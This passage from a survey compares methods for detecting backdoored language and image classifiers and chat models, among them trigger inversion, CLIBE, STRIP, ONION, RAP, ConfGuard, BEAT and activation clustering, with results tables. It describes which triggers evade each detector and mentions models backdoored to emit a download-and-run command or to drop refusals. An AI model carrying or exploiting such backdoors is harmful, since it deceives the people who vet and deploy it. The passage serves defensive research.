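T-Miner handles discrete words by training a second language model to edit random sentences as little as possible while making the suspect classifier give the target label. T-Miner then collects the words that these edits introduce and checks whether any is an outlier in the classifier's internal representations. The number of labels matters less than in Neural Cleanse because T-Miner compares words rather than labels.

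PICCOLO and DBS instead make the choice of words continuous, so that gradient descent can adjust it. They give every word in the vocabulary a probability of belonging to the trigger, and the suspect model receives a blend of words weighted by these probabilities. This blend may not correspond to any real text. DBS therefore guides the search gradually towards actual words by changing a temperature setting, which controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the vocabulary. PICCOLO delays the step that turns its raw values into probabilities, which leaves the search less constrained, and then tests how sharply the suspect model distinguishes the likely trigger words.

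PICCOLO and DBS both judge a trigger by its strength instead of its size. In the experiments in *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), PICCOLO's score was the attack success rate of the words it recovered, and DBS's score was the lowest loss its search reached. A fixed threshold on either score can work when there are only two labels, but the Neural Cleanse rule cannot. Zeng and colleagues describe both methods as excellent at detecting models with Level 1 backdoors, although their performance also depends on how the attacker trained the model.

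The TrojAI programme provides broader but less specific evidence. Reese and colleagues report that trigger searches performed acceptably in more than half of its rounds, which covered both images and text. They also found that these searches can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label, or when a trigger closely resembles ordinary data. The searches often need a lot of computation and careful tuning.

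### Separating triggers from naturally strong words

A naturally positive word and a planted trigger can both make a model label a review positive, but in different ways. The word "magnificent" makes the model's internal activity more like its activity on other positive reviews, whereas a neutral trigger can change the label without this effect. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to penalise naturally strong words in its search, lowering a candidate string's rank if the model's internal activity on it resembled its activity on genuine samples of the target label.

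An ordinary blacklist first removed the most obvious sentiment words. The search then ranked single tokens and kept the best 20. It extended these one token at a time, up to three tokens, trying the possible orders and keeping the best 20 at each step. On five backdoored and five clean copies of Flan-T5-small, the results separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones. The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model. The experiment used only one trigger phrase and one task, and ten models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of five about a third of the time.

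In 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the penalty with one that measures the direction of a change. If $\phi(x)$ is the model's internal activity on a sample $x$, adding the candidate string changes it by $\phi(x,z) - \phi(x)$. The new penalty $C_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between this change and $\phi(x') - \phi(x)$, the direction from the sample to a genuine sample $x'$ of the target label. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The search minimises

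$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z),$$

so it favours strings that change the answer without making the sample resemble the target label. With this penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th to second place, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th. Li and colleagues call the approach class subspace orthogonalization, or CSO.

One version of CSO searches over tokens and can recover the trigger. A faster version searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and only detects that a backdoor exists. When there are five or more labels, both versions compare the strongest label with the rest. When there are fewer than five, they flag a model if the average margin in favour of the target label exceeds 0.9, which avoids Neural Cleanse's problem with two labels.

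### Detection rates at Level 1

Li and colleagues tested CSO on two sizes of Flan-T5 and on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. One task had two sentiment labels and the other had seven topics. They planted either "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb", sometimes changing the labels of the poisoned examples and sometimes leaving them correct. Each setting had ten backdoored models, with ten clean models for each combination of model and task. These are the totals over all four models at the higher poisoning rate:

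| Method | Two labels: backdoored models detected | Two labels: clean models flagged | Seven labels: backdoored models detected | Seven labels: clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, token search | 152 of 160 (95%) | 3 of 40 | 153 of 160 (96%) | 2 of 40 |
| CSO, embedding search | 142 of 160 (89%) | 4 of 40 | 139 of 160 (87%) | 6 of 40 |
| PICCOLO | 120 of 160 (75%) | 6 of 40 | 35 of 160 (22%) | 2 of 40 |
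| DBS | 74 of 160 (46%) | 29 of 40 | 44 of 160 (28%) | 25 of 40 |

A detection counted only if the method also identified the correct target label. DBS may have flagged some backdoored models but identified the wrong label, which would explain how it flagged a larger share of clean models than it "detected" among backdoored ones. Without the penalty, CSO's token search detected very few backdoored models and flagged almost every clean one. At the lower poisoning rate, which Li and colleagues tested on fewer combinations of model and task, the full token search detected 143 of 160 backdoored models (89%).

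The comparison probably overstates CSO's advantage. Li and colleagues ran the older methods themselves and changed some of their settings, for example limiting PICCOLO's trigger to three words instead of seven. They also illustrated the choice of the 0.9 threshold on clean and backdoored models much like those in the tests. Someone with a single suspect model would not have such a set. PICCOLO still did well on some models, such as the smaller Qwen3 on the two-label task, where it detected 37 of 40 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. All six of its false positives with two labels came from the larger Flan-T5.

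CSO's token search flagged 5 of 80 clean models as backdoored, or about 6%, but with so few models the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14%. At 6%, most of the models flagged in a repository where backdoors are rare would be clean.

Trigger recovery could help to sort these flags. In each group of ten models with the planted trigger "Tell me seriously", the token search recovered between 22 and 30 of the 30 trigger tokens (three per model). PICCOLO recovered at most 6, and DBS at most 3. Even when these older methods correctly flagged a model, they had usually found a different string that changed the answer.

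The token search is slow, however. It took 1,400 minutes, or more than 23 hours, to check one 0.6-billion-parameter model with two labels. The embedding search took 20 minutes, PICCOLO took 60 and DBS took 8. The token search repeats its work for every label and takes longer as the trigger grows, so a seven-label model with a long trigger phrase would take much longer to check.

CSO also assumes that the trigger is not typical of the target label. Li and colleagues tested a trigger made of strongly positive words, and neither version detected any of the ten backdoored models. But this backdoor was less well hidden. Other positive words also set it off, with a median attack success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for the models with the neutral phrase. ONION, which detects improbable words, found and removed the trigger words from the inputs. It also caught "mb" but missed "Tell me seriously",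 so each kind of detector catches some triggers that the other misses.

### Changing weights to detect Level 2 backdoors

All these searches look for particular words that work on many inputs, but a Level 2 backdoor may have no such words. Zeng and colleagues therefore designed CLIBE to look for signs of a backdoor in the model's weights. They reasoned that a backdoored classifier needs some mechanism to recognise the trigger and switch the label. This mechanism is inactive on clean text, but a small change to the weights might activate it without the trigger.

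CLIBE takes passages from general text, such as Wikipedia articles, and keeps those that the suspect model labels with high confidence. For each pair of labels, it selects up to 80 passages with one label and searches for a small change to the weights that makes the model give them the other label. The search alters only three weight matrices in one attention layer, a part of the model that combines information from different words. It also limits the size of the change, because a large enough change could make any model give every text the same label.

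CLIBE then tries the altered model on passages that played no part in the search. If the change has activated a backdoor, it should affect these passages in much the same way. If the model is clean, the change should work less consistently beyond the passages it was fitted to. For each new passage, CLIBE subtracts the highest score of any other label from the target label's score. It sorts the differences into narrow bins and calculates their entropy,

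$$-\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} \ln \frac{n_i}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of differences and $n_i$ is the number in bin $i$. The entropy is 0 if all the differences fall into one bin and about 2.08 if they spread evenly over eight. CLIBE flags a model if its lowest entropy for any pair of labels is below 2.0. In one example, a toxicity classifier with a style backdoor had an entropy of 1.11, and a clean one had an entropy of 2.89. Because the threshold is fixed, CLIBE can judge a classifier with two labels.

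Zeng and colleagues also supported this reasoning with a proof for a simple two-layer network and idealised data. Under their assumptions, a small change to a backdoored network's weights can move most samples to the target label, but no change that small can do so in a clean network. The proof doesn't cover real language models, so the case for CLIBE depends mainly on its experiments.

The main experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on four classification datasets. Each backdoor used one of three kinds of Level 2 trigger (a machine-written continuation of the text, a style or a syntax) to produce a fixed target label. Averaged over the models and datasets, CLIBE detected 97% of models with the continuation trigger, 95% with style and 89% with syntax, at a false positive rate of about 3%. DBS detected 68%, 25% and 20%, and PICCOLO averaged below 40% for every kind.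 Zeng and colleagues gave the older methods an advantage by choosing the thresholds that worked best for them, while keeping the false positive rate at or below 10%.

DBS's average detection rates combine very different results. It detected every RoBERTa model with a style backdoor on one sentiment dataset, but only 2.5% on another. Zeng and colleagues found that PICCOLO and DBS can sometimes recover words that work for a Level 2 backdoor if the clean samples happen to suit the search. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose such samples deliberately.

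CLIBE was weaker against backdoors that affect only inputs with one particular original label. Among BERT models with such backdoors, it detected 96% of those with the style trigger, 75% with the continuation trigger, and 58% with the syntax trigger. In the main experiments, the attackers poisoned 10% of the training data, a much higher share than in many of the Level 1 tests.

CLIBE's settings may not transfer easily to newer models either. When Li and colleagues adapted it to Flan-T5 and Qwen3, they had to reduce the permitted weight change because the original limit made the search unstable on Qwen3. On the two-label task, the adapted version detected only 38 of 160 models with Level 1 backdoors and flagged 22 of 40 clean ones. With seven labels, it detected 15 of 160 and flagged 34 of 40. The low detection rates are not a fair test, since CLIBE was built for Level 2 backdoors, but that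 doesn't explain the false positives on clean models.

Zeng and colleagues also used CLIBE to scan 49 popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They found one that probably had a Level 2 backdoor and sent the site evidence of its behaviour. A false positive rate of 3% would produce one or two flags among 49 clean models, so the evidence of what the model does on triggered inputs matters more than its entropy score.

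## How well does STRIP's test of perturbed inputs work on text?

STRIP, which checks inputs rather than models, was first developed for image classifiers. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that most backdoor triggers work on almost any input. Such a trigger should keep working when the rest of the input changes. If a sticker makes a classifier label a photo of a dog "horse", the label should stay "horse" when other photos are overlaid on the picture. Without the sticker, the overlays should make the classifier's prediction uncertain.

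### Measuring the model's certainty

STRIP makes $N$ copies of an input, usually 100, and blends each with a different clean image. The classifier gives copy $n$ a probability $y_{n,i}$ for each of its $M$ labels. STRIP calculates the entropy of these probabilities and averages it over the copies:

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n.$$

Entropy is 0 bits when the classifier is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 M$, when all $M$ labels are equally likely. STRIP flags the input if $H$ is at or below a threshold.

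With two labels, the maximum entropy is 1 bit. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the altered copies of a clean review probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. Each copy has an entropy of $-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.4\log_2 0.4)$, or about 0.97 bits. If a trigger in another review keeps the probabilities near 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and any threshold between the two values separates the triggered review from the clean one.

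The formula averages the classifier's uncertainty about each copy and does not measure disagreement between copies. If the classifier labeled half the copies positive and the other half negative, each with 99% confidence, the average would still be 0.08 bits, and STRIP would flag the input even though the predicted label differed between copies. The method therefore works only if the alterations make clean inputs ambiguous, as blending two pictures often does.

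The defender has no triggered inputs, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues chose a false positive rate, fitted a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images, and set the threshold at the value below which that share of the distribution lies. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold should be 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.27 bits, close to the 0.28 they used. STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85% of triggered images at the same false positive rate.

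### Replacing words instead of blending images

Texts can't be laid over one another as images can, so Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) replaced words instead. Their *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* presents STRIP-ViTA, a version of STRIP for images, text and audio. For text, it replaces a random 70% of the words in each copy of the input with the most characteristic words of another text, to disturb the classifier as much as possible.

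With two labels, STRIP-ViTA's detection rate depended on where the replacement words came from. On IMDB film reviews, it detected 89.7% of triggered reviews at a false positive rate of 3% when the words came from both positive and negative reviews. Detection rose to about 98% when the words came only from reviews of the class opposite to the model's first answer. Using both kinds probably worked less well because a clean positive review filled with words from another positive review stays clearly positive, so its entropy is as low as that of a triggered review.

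The detection rate also depends heavily on the false positive rate. In one model that sorted consumer complaints into ten categories, STRIP-ViTA detected 96.5% of triggered complaints at a false positive rate of 3%, 80.4% at 1% and 63.1% at 0.5%. In a second model with a different architecture, it detected 99.9%, 93.9% and 86.9% at the same false positive rates.

These triggers were large. The one for film reviews was seven specific words in a text of 100, so more than 90% of the copies would keep at least one of them, though one may not be enough to activate the backdoor. A one-word trigger would remain in only 30% of the copies.

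### ONION and RAP

ONION looks for words that don't belong and never consults the suspect model. It uses a clean copy of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, to calculate the perplexity of the input. For a text of $m$ words to which GPT-2 gives probability $P$, the perplexity is $P^{-1/m}$. As *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) explains, ONION then deletes each word in turn and calculates

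$$\Delta_i = \text{PPL}_0 - \text{PPL}_i,$$

where $\text{PPL}_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $\text{PPL}_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$. Deleting "cf" from "a lifeless cf movie" makes the text much more predictable, so "cf" gets a high score. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold set on clean text and passes the rest to the model. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, summarise its original tests: against five attacks, it cut the attack success rate by over 40% on average and cost about 1% of accuracy on clean text.

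RAP works more like STRIP but makes a single, carefully prepared change to the input. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) first tested how completely a trigger dominates a classifier by putting the trigger "cf" into texts of random words. A backdoored model still gave the target label 99.56% of the time. They concluded that adding a word that lowers the model's confidence on a clean text should barely affect its confidence on a triggered one.

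RAP needs the weights, because it makes such a word by choosing a rare one and adjusting only its embedding. The defender also has to name a label worth protecting, such as "not spam" in an email filter. Let $\delta(x)$ be the drop in the probability of that label when the word is added to text $x$. The adjustment minimises the average of

$$\lambda\,[c_{\text{low}} - \delta(x)]^+ + [\delta(x) - c_{\text{up}}]^+$$

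over clean texts with the protected label, where $[z]^+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises drops smaller than $c_{\text{low}}$, for example 0.1. The second penalises drops larger than $c_{\text{up}}$, since a word that is too strong might shake triggered texts as well. For a false positive rate of 5%, RAP sets the threshold so that 5% of clean texts show a smaller drop, and it flags any input whose drop falls below it. A clean review might go from 0.95 to 0.80, while a triggered one only goes from 0.99 to 0.98. This takes two predictions per input, against 100 or so for STRIP.

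### Rare words and inserted sentences

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, compared the three methods on backdoored BERT classifiers, together with their own method, DAN. They set every threshold for a false positive rate of 5% on clean validation data. The rates on test data were between about 4% and 8%. These are the shares of triggered inputs that each method detected, in whole percentages:

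| Test data | Level 1 trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | Rare word | 2% | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| SST-2 | Inserted sentence | 8% | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | Rare word | 89% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| IMDB | Inserted sentence | 55% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Twitter (offensive or not) | Rare word | 96% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
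| Twitter | Inserted sentence | 100% | 0% | 98% | 100% |

STRIP's results on text varied too much to support a general detection rate. On SST-2 it flagged 2% of the inputs with a rare-word trigger and 5% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. On Twitter, where messages are also short, it detected 96% of the triggered inputs. Word replacement may have removed the trigger from most copies of the SST-2 inputs, but that should have reduced detection as much on Twitter. Chen and colleagues also tested a backdoor planted by a different training method, layer-wise poisoning, and STRIP missed every triggered input on all three datasets.

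ONION struggles with fluent inserted sentences because deleting one word leaves the rest of the sentence in place and may even make the text less predictable, so no single word stands out.

DAN uses the model's internal activity instead of altering the input. At each layer, it measures how far the activity is from that of clean samples, relative to their normal spread, and it scores the input by the layer where the activity is most unusual. Checking every layer matters because the layer that reveals a backdoor differs between attacks. For one rare-word backdoor, the first layer barely separated triggered from clean inputs (AUROC 0.54), while the seventh separated them perfectly.

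### From fixed strings to syntax and style

Chen and colleagues' main comparison does not include Level 2 triggers, which STRIP would probably detect poorly. Replacing 70% of a sentence's words would likely destroy its grammatical pattern or biblical tone, so the altered copies would no longer contain the trigger. RAP adds only one word, which should leave a style mostly intact, although adding it at the front could disrupt a strict sentence pattern.

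For ONION, the change from Level 1 to Level 2 has been measured on a modern chat model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, backdoored Llama-3.1-8B so that it answered triggered requests with a fixed command for downloading and running a script. They counted ONION as successful if removing the suspicious words restored a normal answer. On UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, the results were:

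| Trigger | Level | Triggered inputs detected | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 1 | 54.2% | 0.0% |
| Syntax | 2 | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Biblical style | 2 | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| Shakespearean style | 2 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Poetic style | 2 | 20.0% | 7.1% |

ONION's detection rate drops steeply on Level 2 triggers, but it can also fail on the rare words it was designed to detect. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, it detected less than 4% of the inputs with rare words.

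*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar comparison of methods that alter the input. Its backdoors make a chat model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Deletion removes words one at a time, and Paraphrase translates the input into German and back. Both treat a large change in the answer as suspicious, since altering the input may break the trigger, whereas STRIP looks for an answer that stays the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, Deletion's AUROC fell from 0.921 for a one-word trigger to 0.446 for a syntax trigger, and Paraphrase's fell from 0.862 to 0.655. ONION's rose from 0.670 to 0.758. ONION scored 0.933 on a phrase trigger, so its difficulty with the single word had more to do with that word than with the attack's level.

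### Triggers that work on only some classes

STRIP also assumes that a trigger works whatever else the input contains. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers with source-specific triggers, which break this assumption because they are meant to change the label only for images of a chosen class. For example, a pair of glasses might make a face recogniser mistake one employee for the chief executive but have no effect on anyone else. In one of the paper's models, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the chosen class and 12% of other images. The model had to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture, so the trigger no longer dominated its internal activity.

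The experiments used classifiers for 43 kinds of traffic sign. Neural Cleanse flagged the target label in only 89 of 1,376 backdoored models (6.5%). It also flagged 3,096 of the 57,792 labels without a backdoor (5.4%), so it was barely more likely to flag a target label than any other. Activation clustering, which looks for two separate groups among the training examples of a class, found no clear split.

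With STRIP, the entropies of triggered and clean images overlapped because blending a triggered stop sign with a speed limit sign weakens the "stop sign" features that the backdoor also depends on. Tang and colleagues gave STRIP an unrealistic advantage by blending inputs only with images from the chosen class, but a threshold that caught 95% of triggered images still flagged 54.2% of clean ones.

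Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged this weakness in *STRIP*. In their test on CIFAR-10, triggered and clean images had visibly different entropy distributions, but a defender would need some triggered images to use the difference.

These 2019 results are for images, and among text classifiers, they apply only to those with three or more labels. In a two-label sentiment classifier whose target label is "positive", the trigger only needs to change negative reviews, so every such backdoor already has a single source class. On a task with many labels, such as sorting complaints, a source-specific trigger would cause STRIP much the same trouble as it did with traffic signs.

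### What replaces label entropy when a model writes text

Like Neural Cleanse, STRIP needs a list of labels, which a chat model lacks. ConfGuard instead tracks the probability the model assigns to each token it writes. In ordinary writing, the probability of the most likely token drops at the many points where several words would do. A model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence may show no such drops, which Wang and colleagues call sequence lock. ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens whose probability exceeds 0.99, resets the count to zero whenever a token doesn't, and stops the answer once the count passes 10.

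Repetition in training explains the effect. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and the model trains on the data three times, the target sentence appears 3,000 times but each clean answer appears only three times. At a 1% poisoning rate, the target sentence would appear 300 times, so the effect might be weaker.

ConfGuard does not use the trigger to detect an attack, and its detection rate hardly depended on the trigger's level. On the five triggers in the table above, it detected between 98.6% and 100% of triggered inputs, with false positive rates of 4.3% to 6.4%. Across three chat models and three datasets, it detected at least 93% of triggered inputs for every trigger. The false positive rate varied more, and averaged 18.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training included similar questions, which made its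 confidence in its answers unusually high. ConfGuard added only 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds, while ONION doubled the response time.

All the target behaviours in these tests were fixed strings: the script command, a sentence recommending a website and a piece of web code. ConfGuard is well suited to detecting these. If a model wrote a new advertisement or hostile remark each time, its output would have the usual points where several next words are plausible, and ConfGuard would have no way to flag it. Its success at Level 2 therefore shows that it can handle varied triggers when the target behaviour is a fixed string.

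BEAT, the method of Yi and colleagues, copes with varied answers by monitoring the model's refusals, which stay the same. The defender keeps a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and adds each incoming input to the end of it. The model still refuses the probe when the input is ordinary or is a harmful request without the trigger. When the input contains the trigger, the model stops refusing and starts to comply with the probe as well.

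To measure the change, BEAT samples $K = 10$ answers to the probe alone and 10 to the probe with the input, keeping only about the first ten words because refusals come early. A separate model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. BEAT then finds the cheapest way of matching one set of answers to the other:

$$D = \min_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{ij}\, d(Y_i, Y'_j),$$

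where $d$ is the cosine distance between an answer $Y_i$ to the probe alone and an answer $Y'_j$ to the combined text. The weights $f_{ij}$ are at least 0, and each row and column of them sums to $1/K$. $D$ is near 0 if the model refuses every time and large if refusals have turned into compliance. BEAT flags the input if $D$ exceeds a threshold.

BEAT detected every request containing a Level 1 trigger (a word, a phrase or a long string) at a false positive rate of 5%. Yi and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and five models that other researchers had backdoored through human-feedback training, with 100 triggered requests in each test set. The AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to 0.937 on the syntax trigger, and averaging over three probes raised it to 0.965. The drop may have occurred because joining two texts can disturb the sentence pattern that the trigger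 depends on.

BEAT can find only backdoors that switch off refusals. A trigger that makes a model praise a politician or write vulnerable code would leave the answer to the probe unchanged. BEAT also flags many jailbreaks, with an average AUROC above 0.96, because they switch off refusals too. This is useful for blocking harmful requests, but a flag doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

### Why an input filter cannot clear a model in advance

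An input filter can act only when a trigger arrives. If a company runs STRIP for a month on a backdoored model, with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, and the attacker sends no triggers, STRIP flags about 1% of requests. It would do the same with a clean model, so the company learns nothing about the backdoor. The filter also protects only that company's service, so anyone who runs the same model without one remains exposed. At Level 4, where the model itself judges when to act, there may never be a triggered input to catch.

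An input that STRIP correctly flags contains the trigger, which Neural Cleanse has to search for. But the flag comes during an attack, too late for someone deciding whether to deploy the model. Hasan and Hossain tried to draw out backdoors before deployment by feeding a model's output back to it as the next input, so that the conversation drifted towards the data used in fine-tuning. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, from 23 of the 120 combinations of model and opening prompt. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in one of 120. Their backdoors made the models print openly malicious strings, which are far easier to recognise than a subtle bias.

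## How well does activation clustering separate poisoned examples?

Activation clustering searches a classifier's training data for poisoned examples, so it can expose a backdoor before anyone uses the model. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) that a backdoored classifier can give two examples the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary film review "negative" because the review is critical, but a poisoned one "negative" because of the trigger, even if the rest is full of praise. This difference should show in the classifier's activations, the numbers its internal units produce while it processes an input.

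### Splitting each label in two

The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data. They then run every training example through it, record the activations of the last hidden layer, and group them by label. In tests on handwritten digits, the last hidden layer alone worked better than all the layers together, perhaps because early layers mostly respond to simple features that have little to do with the backdoor.

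A recording can contain many numbers, and distances between recordings become less informative as that count grows. Chen and colleagues therefore reduced each recording to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources of variation. Using six or 14 numbers worked about equally well.

The k-means algorithm, with $k = 2$, then splits each label's examples into two clusters. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The defender does not need any examples already known to be clean.

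### Judging the split

K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contains poison, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poison. The quickest test is to compare the sizes of the two clusters. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, poisoned examples nearly always ended up in a cluster of their own, so a label with 10% poison split roughly 90/10. Clean labels often split close to 50/50, though some split 70/30.

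Another test measures how well the clusters separate. For example $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance from the other examples in its cluster and $b_i$ its average distance from those in the other cluster. Its silhouette score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

The average over all examples is close to 1 for two compact, distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping clusters. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a label as poisoned if the average exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

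In the third test, exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new classifier without the suspect cluster and uses it to label the removed examples. If they are clean, most should get the same label they had in the training data. If they are poisoned, most should get the label they had before the attacker changed it, because the new classifier has never learned the trigger. The defender divides the number that get their training label by the number that get the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison.

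Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews, labelled them negative, and put them in the training data, where they made up about 10% of the negative class. Activation clustering separated the poisoned reviews perfectly. The two clusters contained 4,798 and 479 reviews, with a silhouette score of 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the same class without poison. A summary of the smaller cluster's vocabulary listed the signature alongside "good" and "fun", so the method also recovered the trigger. But the experiment tested only one Level 1 trigger, a made-up word that is about as distinctive as a trigger can be because it appears in no genuine review.

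The image results were nearly as good. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. The result for traffic signs was perfect. Deciding whether a cluster was poisoned was harder than forming the clusters. One poisoned class of traffic signs split 29/71 and a clean class of digits split 30/70, so no size threshold could reliably separate such cases. The silhouette score of that traffic sign class was 0.09 with or without poison. Reclassification was correct for all ten classes in the comparison, with ratios of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, but it requires training another model.

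### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examined activations one label at a time, but they scored each example instead of forming clusters. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations for example $x_i$ and $\hat{R}$ the average over all examples with the same label. The method finds the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most around this average (the top singular vector of the centred data), and gives each example the score

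$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2.$$

If the poisoned examples cause most of the variation, they lie far out along $v$ and get the highest scores. The defender assumes an upper limit on how many examples the attacker poisoned, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each label, and retrains the model.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a label with 5,000 clean ones. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but removing the rest was enough to stop the attack. Retraining lowered the attack success rate from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% of a model trained only on clean data.

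The method's drawback is false positives, since it never tests whether a label contains any poison. If the defender allows for 100 poisoned examples per label, the method removes 150 from each. A label with 900 clean and 100 poisoned examples loses at least 50 clean ones. A label with 1,000 clean examples and no poisoned ones loses 150, a false positive rate of 15%.

### From 100 poisoned examples to 10

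Suppose that 1,000 training reviews have the label "negative" and 100 of them are poisoned. The average activations of the poisoned and clean reviews lie 5 units apart. Half of the reviews are about comedies and half about horror films, and the averages for these genres lie 2 units apart in an unrelated direction. A group that makes up a share $p$ of the examples and lies a distance $d$ from the rest adds

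$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

to the variance in that direction. The poison adds $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 25 = 2.25$ and the genres add $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 1$. If the remaining variation is the same in every direction, $v$ points towards the poison and the poisoned reviews stand out.

If only 10 of the 1,000 reviews are poisoned, they add only $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 25$, or about 0.25, to the variance, even though they are just as unusual as before. The direction $v$ therefore follows genre, and the poisoned reviews score no higher than the others. Clustering can fail in the same way, because k-means also tends to produce splits that account for a lot of variance. It might produce two clusters of about 500 reviews, comedies in one and horror films in the other, with a few poisoned reviews in each. The label would then pass the size test as clean.

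In a related result, Tran and colleagues proved that their method is certain to separate poisoned from clean examples when the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and the variance within each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The required distance is about $7.7\sigma$ when 10% of the examples are poisoned and $24.5\sigma$ when 1% are. The guarantee rests on cautious assumptions, so the method may still work at smaller distances.

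Topic may matter less than the example suggests, because training a classifier does little to separate examples that share a label. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, clustering still separated poisoned examples from clean ones, rather than one digit from another, with about 99.9% accuracy. Tran and colleagues got similar results after merging cats and dogs. However, neither study tested poison rates as low as 1%, and a language model that learned to distinguish topics in pretraining may retain more of those distinctions when it is trained as a classifier.

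### Triggers that resemble ordinary features

Both methods also fail if the classifier processes triggered and clean examples similarly. Tang and colleagues found this first, with triggers that work on only one class of images. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) also found it in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, using everyday objects as triggers. They photographed ten volunteers with and without items such as sunglasses, a bandana or a temporary tattoo, and trained face recognisers to identify anyone with the chosen item as one particular person.

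Activation clustering had a false positive rate of 58% to 74% and missed 35% to 76% of the poisoned photos, so it did no better than flagging photos at random. Spectral signatures detected about 40% of the poisoned photos, and retraining without the flagged photos lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Wenger and colleagues found that triggered and clean photos activated many of the same units. They suggested that the models already had features for real objects like the triggers, but not for the artificial patterns used in earlier tests.

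Some of the failure may be due to the high poisoning rate rather than the objects. Both methods assume that poisoned examples are a minority within their label, but here poisoned photos made up 25% of the whole training set and all had the same label. By the paper's figures, that is about 143 poisoned photos, compared with about 43 clean ones for an average person.

### CUBE on words, syntax and style

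*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2022) introduced CUBE, the main successor to activation clustering for text, built for language models such as BERT. Like activation clustering, CUBE trains a model on the suspect data and reduces its last-layer activations to 10 numbers per example. It then uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups set in advance. For each label, CUBE keeps the largest group and discards the rest.

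Cui and colleagues tested it on short film-review sentences with 10% of the training data poisoned. They measured the attack success rate after retraining rather than the share of poisoned examples detected:

| Trigger | Level | No filter | CUBE | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 1 | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 1 | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Syntax | 2 | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
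| Style | 2 | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

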